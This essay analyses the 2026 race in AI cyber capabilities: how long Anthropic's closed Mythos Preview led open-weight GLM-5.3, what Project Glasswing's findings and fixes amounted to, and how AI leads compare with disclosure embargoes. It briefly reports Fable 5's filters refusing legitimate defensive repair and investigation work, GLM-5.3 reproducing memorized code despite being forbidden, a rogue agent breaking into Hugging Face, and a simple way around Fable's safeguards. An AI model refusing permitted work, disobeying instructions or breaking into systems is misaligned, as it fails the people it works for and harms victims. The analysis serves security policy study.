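Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). For the next four months, its partners in Project Glasswing could search for flaws with a model that, in Anthropic's judgement, no open-weight release had matched.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. The weights were public by 28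 August.

Z.ai's restriction was a short version of what Anthropic had done in April, but with an end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview kept its lead for the last two weeks only because Z.ai chose to wait.

Z.ai caught up quickly. GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai attributes the new hacking skills to further training on longer and more varied tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Outsiders who judged the lead by GLM-5.2 in July would have had little warning of this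 improvement.

In late September Anthropic published its own comparison, in which each model made 410 attempts to build a working browser exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times (14%) and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12%), according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time. The results are also consistent with a real advantage of several percentage points for Mythos Preview, so they show that the two models were close but not that they were equal.

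*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that an open-weight rival is dangerous. But the comparison also shows that a competitor nearly matched Anthropic's most closely guarded model within five months, which doesn't help Anthropic sell its models.

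In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting back four months from GLM-5.3's August release gives April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.3's weights became public 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is near the short end of AISI's range.

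### Choosing an end date

Other choices would make the same lead shorter.

| Possible end of Mythos Preview's lead | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 |
| The weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, are due | 27 July | 111 |
| Z.ai's partners can use GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 |

The case for June rests on tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that both found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models. Their tests were narrower than those of the government institutes. Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare that month, already called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which anyone could run a model as capable as Anthropic's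 Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

July is a stronger candidate for the end of the closed models' lead on one test and a very weak one on another. As of April, only Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5 had completed one of AISI's full simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later completed one such attack, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten.

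The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An attacker who needed a finished exploit for one of these flaws would not have got it from Kimi K3.

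GLM-5.3 shows a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives Z.ai's own figures comparing it with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on CyberGym, which tests how well a model can find known flaws, at 84.5 to 83.8. It was well behind on ExploitBench, at 54.4 to 78.0. The ExploitBench gap is compatible with Anthropic's finding of near parity because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the April model. By the time Z.ai had nearly caught up with that model, Anthropic had a better one that still led in building exploits.

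In October the security company Irregular published another evaluation, using 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model moved from one compromised application to internal services, found other routes through the network and repaired its own attack tools when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the lead in months can't be calculated from the two results. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 was only at the start of that progression, the lead would be about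 eight months.

Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of this kind. It had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked models to find them. In about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that it examined, the model had drawn on memorized code from the program. A model that has memorized the original code can look for what the testers changed, but this does not help it find an undiscovered flaw that has always been there. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memorized code, so the problem exaggerates how well both open and closed models find flaws. It distorts the measured lead only if some models have memorized more of the code than others.

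By Epoch's estimate, the lead may not have ended in August. The estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so at its release it matched models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still short of the April models, whereas CAISI's estimate puts it roughly level with them.

The start date is also a choice, because developers test and use their models internally before announcing them. Anthropic had the capability before 7 April, and Z.ai had it before 14 August. Other closed models also matter, because a government or criminal group with a private system as capable as Mythos Preview would not have had to wait for an open-weight model. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, and the Chinese security company 360 said in June that its own system had matched Mythos, though nobody outside the company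 verified this.

For defenders, the most useful measure of a closed model's lead runs from the day they can start using the model to the day an attacker can run something comparable without supervision. By that measure, Mythos Preview's lead in building browser exploits could sensibly be dated from 7 April to 28 August. A defender worried about attacks on whole networks might reasonably count only to late July.

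### Whether attacks followed

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected that the warnings about GLM-5.3 went further than the evidence supported. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises his earlier argument that downloading a model's weights does not give people its full abilities, because they also need computing power and the right tools to run it.

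GLM-5.3 had been public for 39 days when Lambert wrote, and nothing like WannaCry had come to light. This is evidence against an immediate and obvious disaster, because WannaCry struck 28 days after the EternalBlue exploit became public. But EternalBlue was a finished exploit, whereas somebody using GLM-5.3 has to build one, choose victims and get into their networks.

The absence of reports is much weaker evidence that quieter attacks haven't happened. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and even then they can seldom tell from the exploit or its effects which model helped write it. No one records what people do with private copies of GLM-5.3, so its misuse could be common and still go unnoticed.

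The more likely a serious attack was to be publicly linked to the model within 39 days, the stronger the silence is as evidence that none took place. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that such an attack had taken place. If 90% of such attacks would have been traced to the model in that time, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 9%. If only 20% would have been, it should fall only to about 44%. These percentages are invented, but 20% seems closer to the truth for espionage and 90% for something like WannaCry.

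Lambert's objection also concerns the harm that followed the end of the lead, and doesn't settle whether the lead had ended. Attackers may have had the capability but rarely used it, perhaps because old, unpatched flaws were still easier to exploit. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Baptista and Chen report that the AI company Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

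Later in October, Epoch AI reported giving GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received, much as Anthropic's researchers had done with Mythos Preview. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A criminal group could easily afford that, so computing power is a weaker barrier than Lambert's earlier argument assumed, at least for this kind of attack. The group would still need people who could set the model up for the task and deliver the exploit before Firefox updated itself.

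## What did defenders do with the first such lead?

Project Glasswing's partners had Claude Mythos Preview for 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched it at building browser exploits. In that time they found flaws far faster than people could repair them. Eleven days after the download appeared, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Anthropic's latest totals for open-source software were 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes. The partners also fixed flaws in their own products, but outsiders can't count those fixes.

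### Who could use the model

Anthropic named 11 launch partners on 7 April 2026: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave model access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Most of the support therefore paid for running the model, and much less paid for people to repair what it found.

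On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not name them.

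About 200 organisations now had such tools, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights were public 87 days later, so a partner that joined in June had a head start of less than three months.

Anthropic released two newer models of the same class that summer, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for everyone.

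| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models |
| --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met the security requirements |
| 9 June | The general public (Fable 5, with safeguards) |
| 12 June | Nobody, in the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The general public again (Fable 5) |
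| By 21 August | Business customers, who could get the results of Mythos 5 scans |

Harvey (2026), in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, describes Fable 5 as the first model of this class that ordinary customers could use. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but came with filters meant to block misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged complaints that the filters blocked too much. Defenders outside the partnership therefore got less help from Fable than the partners got from Mythos. For example, Fable refused to search for related flaws when Madhavapeddy was repairing his OCaml library in August.

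Three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as essentially asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws. Defenders make the same request, which shows how hard it is to block attackers without also blocking defenders. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so the original partners could presumably keep using it.

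### Who had to wait

The first group was mostly American. Anthropic named only one bank, JPMorganChase, but a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also taken part from the start (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The trade publication Payment Expert (2026) reported that the group appeared to include no European-based institution.

In April, Reuters' sources expected European banks to get access to Mythos within days or weeks. In early May, EU officials were still pressing Anthropic to let them test the model, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Later that month, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said British banks still had no access, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. He thought Anthropic was willing to provide it but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up" with the US administration.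 By July, very few banks in Britain had access, and most of those were the British operations of US lenders, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic said then that it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States.

Some governments did not have to wait for access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring, so British officials could measure how dangerous the model was before most British banks could use it to check their own systems. Banks and smaller firms without access could still search for flaws with models already on sale. Anthropic said in May that these models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

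On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview regularly without permission, with help from somebody who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The technology news site TNW says the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond one supplier's systems.

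By August Anthropic had a way to share the model's results without sharing the model. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work. TNW objected that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

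OpenAI also restricted its strongest security tools to people it had vetted, but its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, included much smaller organisations than Glasswing's launch partners. Its first cohort included the specialist security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to the site that carries Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026). OpenAI also gave early access to its Daybreak project to a person who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby. Anthropic had its own programme for verified security professionals, which let them use its publicly available models without some of the usual safeguards, so the two companies differed less than a comparison with Glasswing alone suggests.

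### From a candidate to an installed fix

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. A typical finding goes through these steps:

1. A model produces a candidate, which may be a crash or only a suspected flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
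3. The maintainers receive the report privately.
4. They work out a repair and release it.
5. Users install the new version.

Some candidate vulnerabilities go straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers have asked to see all of them. Anthropic tallies findings only up to the release of a fix, and warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that forged certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have released a fix, but Anthropic's count doesn't show how many devices have installed it.

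The figures below cover flaws of every severity. The number of candidates in May comes from an update Anthropic published that month. The other May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quoted them the day after Anthropic published them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
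| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes released | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled between May and November, counting flaws of every severity. In May Anthropic drew more attention to serious flaws, of which it had reported 530 and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Those figures excluded flaws of medium and low severity, so comparing the 14% with the November share would make progress seem to have slipped.

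The number of flaws without a fix still grew. Between the two counts, maintainers released about three fixes a day while Anthropic sent them at least 21 reports a day. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. Fixing them at three a day would take about four years, even if no more reports arrived. Some will never need a fix, because they are false alarms or the maintainers don't consider them dangerous.

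Checking was slow too. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17% of the total, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after such a review and 3,225 without one. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic said it had not yet reported many others because it lacked the capacity.

Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports by November, so the long delay in fixing the flaws wasn't mainly due to maintainers ignoring their email. Several told Anthropic in May that they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The company said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the flaws that nobody had patched yet.

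The partners' work on their own products is harder to assess. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks then issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German site about AI, points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. The public record therefore understates what defenders achieved with the lead by an amount outsiders can't determine.

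Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this is because a company can fix its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure.

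### Why 217 and 629 count different things

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is much harsher about the project, and its post *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". Its main evidence is that Anthropic had marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed by 2 November, 15 more than in early September. Another 1,654 were duplicates (1,670 in one of the post's tables), and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws.

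VulnCheck got the figure of 217 by counting the entries labelled "fixed" in a ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside its running count. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which, to Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers have released a fix, whatever their label in the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the details of the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details since publishing the hash. Anthropic withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes.

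Anthropic's delay in publishing details, which has usually been about 45 days after a patch, may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Anthropic had counted 421 fixes by 8 September. These were all at least 55 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger still marked only 217 entries as fixed. The labels therefore seem out of date, which is plausible because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. VulnCheck's own search found twice as many published entries, which also suggests that 217 is too low. The 629 figure is probably closer to the truth, though outsiders can't verify it while so many entries remain hidden. By that count, maintainers released 208 fixes between early September and November, not 15.

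VulnCheck also misread the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates don't measure rediscovery by outsiders. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's posts, had found better evidence of rediscovery in September. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

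The two exploited flaws are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two out of 442 is 0.45%, and about the same share of all published flaws appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, so Anthropic's findings were not unusually harmless by this measure. The 442 also exclude most of the flaws Anthropic has reported, because those are still secret.

Garrity's strongest criticism is that Claude rated findings as more severe than maintainers did. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. If nearly every report is marked urgent, a maintainer has to investigate each one to find out which to fix first. Anthropic's 94% rate of confirmed findings doesn't resolve this problem, because it covers only the candidates that the outside firms reviewed and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

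VulnCheck and Anthropic both have products to sell. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck ended its post by advertising its own, while Anthropic benefits if people believe its models find important flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked Anthropic about the criticism but had received no answer by publication. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search, covering 15 projects, in which people check every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but the search never had to deal with the volume that slowed Glasswing down.

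### Sending reports without a human check

On 8 October Anthropic began letting maintainers skip the outside review. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its reviewers had managed to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service, OSS Scanner, scans a project for free and sends the results straight to its maintainers. Each report describes the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts to test and which inputs an attacker might control.

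In a trial of an early version, professional security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report. Eleven were genuine but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm them at once.

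The scanner speeds up reporting by leaving maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established, widely used projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does not suit overworked volunteers. Unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic itself later confirms the flaw. Maintainers can also pause the reports or leave the service.

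Skipping the review has already produced some waste. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November Anthropic put the number sent directly at 3,225, after excluding reports that repeated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. About a third of the unreviewed reports may therefore have given maintainers nothing new to fix, and maintainers may have spent time finding that out.

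### Mozilla, radare2 and curl

How much a project gained from these reports depended heavily on how many people it had available to handle them. Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on Firefox and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, released on 21 April, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes this as roughly two months' work by over 100 developers. Mozilla can also send fixes directly to users through Firefox's own updates. Few of the 680 open-source projects in Anthropic's count are likely to have had similar resources.

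pancake is the pen name of radare2's only maintainer, who enrolled the tool in OSS Scanner in October. It has more than a million lines of code. About two weeks later, at one in the morning, an email arrived with 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the problem. pancake could reproduce every one and saw no false alarms, despite having already fixed all the flaws found with OpenAI's help earlier in the year. radare2's own rules say that known vulnerabilities must be made public and fixed within 24 hours, which was hardly possible for one person with 372 of them.

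pancake's employer, the security company NowSecure, allowed a couple of weeks of paid time for the repairs. With the help of three AI coding agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. That is almost a third of the number of fixes that Anthropic had counted across 680 projects in seven months. It suggests that a skilled maintainer with paid time and good tools can work through such a list quickly, although few volunteers have an employer willing to pay for it.

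The work also grew. One report could lead to four more bugs nearby, and the original 372 became about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. pancake still had to assess the impact of each flaw, find out when it entered the code, and write a public notice.

curl had a very different experience. In May, Mythos Preview produced five findings that it called confirmed. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and a minor one. Three of the others were false alarms and the fourth was an ordinary bug. By early November, curl had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and published 34 of them. The team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and accepted six as low in severity, with nine still to assess. In other words, it had rejected about three-quarters of those it had decided on.

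By contrast, only one of the 97 findings in Anthropic's trial was wrong. Part of the reason may be that some real bugs give an attacker nothing new, and projects differ on which bugs those are. curl's developers and many outsiders have also searched its code for years, so a new search probably has fewer serious flaws left to find and produces a larger share of doubtful ones. A scanner that is very useful to one project may be mostly a burden to another.

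### How good are fixes written by AI?

If people can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, an obvious remedy is to have AI write the fixes too. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports discouraging results from a test of this by researchers at 1Password, a password manager company. They chose six recent flaws in open-source programs, including Linux, Chrome and the Exim mail server. Developers had already fixed all six, so the researchers could compare the AI's patches with the real ones.

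In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 patch vulnerabilities, using the settings their companies offer to verified security professionals. In some runs a model had a single attempt, in others it could check its work and try again, and in others it could explore freely. The instructions also varied, and some contained wrong information about the flaw or how to fix it. The models made 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 cases in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

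| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failed patches left the flaw in place. Only about 4.5% of all patches added a new flaw, judging by the breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. Some blocked the attack described in the instructions but left the dangerous code in place, where an attacker might reach it by another route.

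Even when all the guidance the models received was correct, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%. It fell to 15% when they were misled about the cause or the remedy. Each attempt cost less than $3 on average, not counting the time an expert needs to decide whether the patch is safe. The researchers concluded that a patch no human has reviewed does more harm than good on average.

These percentages are probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws. The researchers chose flaws whose repair required changes in several places, while many flaws can be fixed just by adding a missing check, as in the invented picture library. After publication, critics told them that their default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The same two models also graded the patches, with people reviewing cases where the models disagreed, so some grades may be wrong.

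*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* compares experiments from October 2024 and September 2025, in which AI models' combined rate of finding and repairing flaws rose from about 50% to between 75% and 80%. These models did better than the ones 1Password tested even though they were older, probably because the problems were simpler.

In the more recent radare2 case, which involved real repairs, pancake found that the patches supplied with Anthropic's reports often needed reworking. Some treated the symptom but not the cause, some ignored design decisions that mattered to the fix, and others missed similar bugs in nearby code. 1Password's researchers had also seen patches that treated only the symptom. But pancake also relied on newer models to make the 200 repairs, while reviewing and testing much of the work by hand. The models made the work much faster, but choosing the right fix still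 required someone who understood the program.

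## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Embargoes and AI leads both give a small group time to prepare before attackers catch up, but they differ in what the group must prepare and how much control it has over that time.

| | Embargo | Closed model's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What insiders hold back | The details of a known flaw | A tool that finds unknown flaws |
| Who has it | The finder, and the vendors and others the finder or vendors tell | The developer and the users it approves |
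| Who sets the end | The finder or the participants, in advance | Nobody in advance |
| Do insiders know what to repair? | Mostly, once vendors have checked their products | No, the list grows as they search |
| What ends it | The agreed date, a leak, rediscovery or an attack | An open-weight model of similar skill, or theft of the closed one |
| Can they extend it? | Yes, if the participants agree and the secret holds | Only if rival developers also wait |

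Embargoes are rarely extended. Project Zero has made five exceptions to its disclosure policy in 12 years, one of them for Spectre and Meltdown. The developer of a closed model has even less control over how long its lead lasts. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview private for years without lengthening its lead over open-weight models. Z.ai lengthened that lead by two weeks when it chose to hold back GLM-5.3.

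### Few insiders, and a clock that others can stop

The Spectre embargo mostly included companies that could write or distribute a fix, and a House committee later asked why it had left out health care, manufacturing and energy. Project Glasswing began in much the same way. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved than technology companies. Anthropic did not invite power and water companies until June. Starting with technology companies makes sense because Apple can protect far more people with one update than a water company can. But the water company also has to install updates, and it needs notice to plan for them.

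People outside the group can end an embargo or an AI lead, and insiders may not know that it has ended. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) collects examples of broken embargoes. The embargo on LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the software that starts a computer, broke eight days before the agreed date in December 2023. In another case, Dell released a fix that cited a security notice from the chip maker AMD, but the notice did not mention the flaw. Jericho could not tell whether Dell had broken an embargo, used the wrong catalogue number or fixed a flaw of its own. The end of an AI lead is just as hard to date. In late August, more than 100 signatories warned of a limited time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. GLM-5.3 was about to become public or had just done so, so by one reasonable measure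 that window was already closing.

The benefits of an embargo and of a closed model's lead also depend on users installing the fixes. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes restarting the browser to apply the update as the last step in dealing with a flaw. A closed model mainly speeds up finding flaws, and an embargo leaves time to fix them, but neither makes users install the fixes. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and seven months later most of those it had reported in open-source software still had no fix.

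### A tool instead of a secret

During an embargo, a vendor can check its products against the flaw and know when it has finished. Someone using a tool to search for flaws cannot know when they have finished, because the tool cannot count the flaws it has missed.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the flaws, for a total of 200. The teams have found 140 of these, leaving about 60. The real number is likely to be higher, since AI models tend to find the same easy flaws and may all miss the hard ones. Overlap makes a flaw harder to keep secret, but it still helps defenders judge how much searching remains.

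Outsiders also find it harder to check claims about a tool they cannot use. flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, a blog post critical of Glasswing, contrasts the project with Project Zero's usual practice of reporting a flaw, waiting for the deadline and then publishing enough detail for anyone to verify the work. This criticism was fair in April but is weaker now, because AISI has tested Mythos Preview and outsiders will be able to use Anthropic's hashes to check individual reports once those reports are public.

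Access to a closed AI model is easier to control than knowledge of an embargoed flaw. An embargo is more likely to fail as more people learn about the flaw. But if a developer uses its model to scan a hospital supplier's code and sends back only the results, the supplier learns only about flaws in its own code. The developer can also cut off a user who gets in without permission, whereas nobody can make an outsider forget a flaw. The developer loses this control if someone steals the model's parameters.

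### An end that nobody schedules

Vendors in an embargo can plan backwards from a disclosure date, while defenders using a closed model have only a range for how long their lead will last, such as AISI's four to seven months. If every length in that range is equally likely, a repair programme that needs six months has a one in three chance of finishing in time. A programme would have to finish within about 4.3 months to have a 90% chance.

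Even the range may be wrong. In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by about eight months. Anyone who had planned on eight months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have expected the lead to last until December, but GLM-5.3's weights were public in August.

The announcement itself may shorten the lead. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, cites Madhavapeddy's finding that a rumour of a flaw is enough for AI agents to find it. Rival developers can similarly learn from news of a model's abilities that those abilities are possible, and which skills to train for. This is a much weaker hint, though, because an agent can follow up a rumour in an evening, while a developer still needs data, computing power and months of work. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so at least one rival was already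 well on the way. There is no good evidence that Z.ai would have taken longer if Anthropic had said nothing.

Silence would also do harm that it does not do in an embargo. People who run ordinary computers can do little about a secret flaw that has no fix, but if they are told to expect better attackers, they can update old machines, test backups and hire staff. Anthropic's announcement gave that warning to defenders who never got to use the model.

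### Others may already have the tool

A closed model's lead is measured against models that anyone can download, so it is a poor guide to what governments can do. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that states such as China could develop equal abilities themselves or copy them by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Embargoes have the same weakness, because an intelligence agency may have known of a flaw for years.

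Repairs help even against a state with a model as good as Mythos Preview, where secrecy doesn't, because the state can no longer use flaws that defenders have found and patched. Against such a state, defenders gain only from the fixes that users install before it attacks. Defenders also gain from the delay when the attacker is a criminal gang that has to wait for an open-weight model.

Defenders also gain more from the end of a lead than from the end of an embargo. According to Aspen Digital, part of the American policy organisation the Aspen Institute, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating its break-in in July, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. AISI lists other advantages of open-weight models, including that users can keep their data private and that no provider can change or withdraw the model. The last advantage mattered to businesses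 that relied on Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic had to switch it off for more than two weeks.

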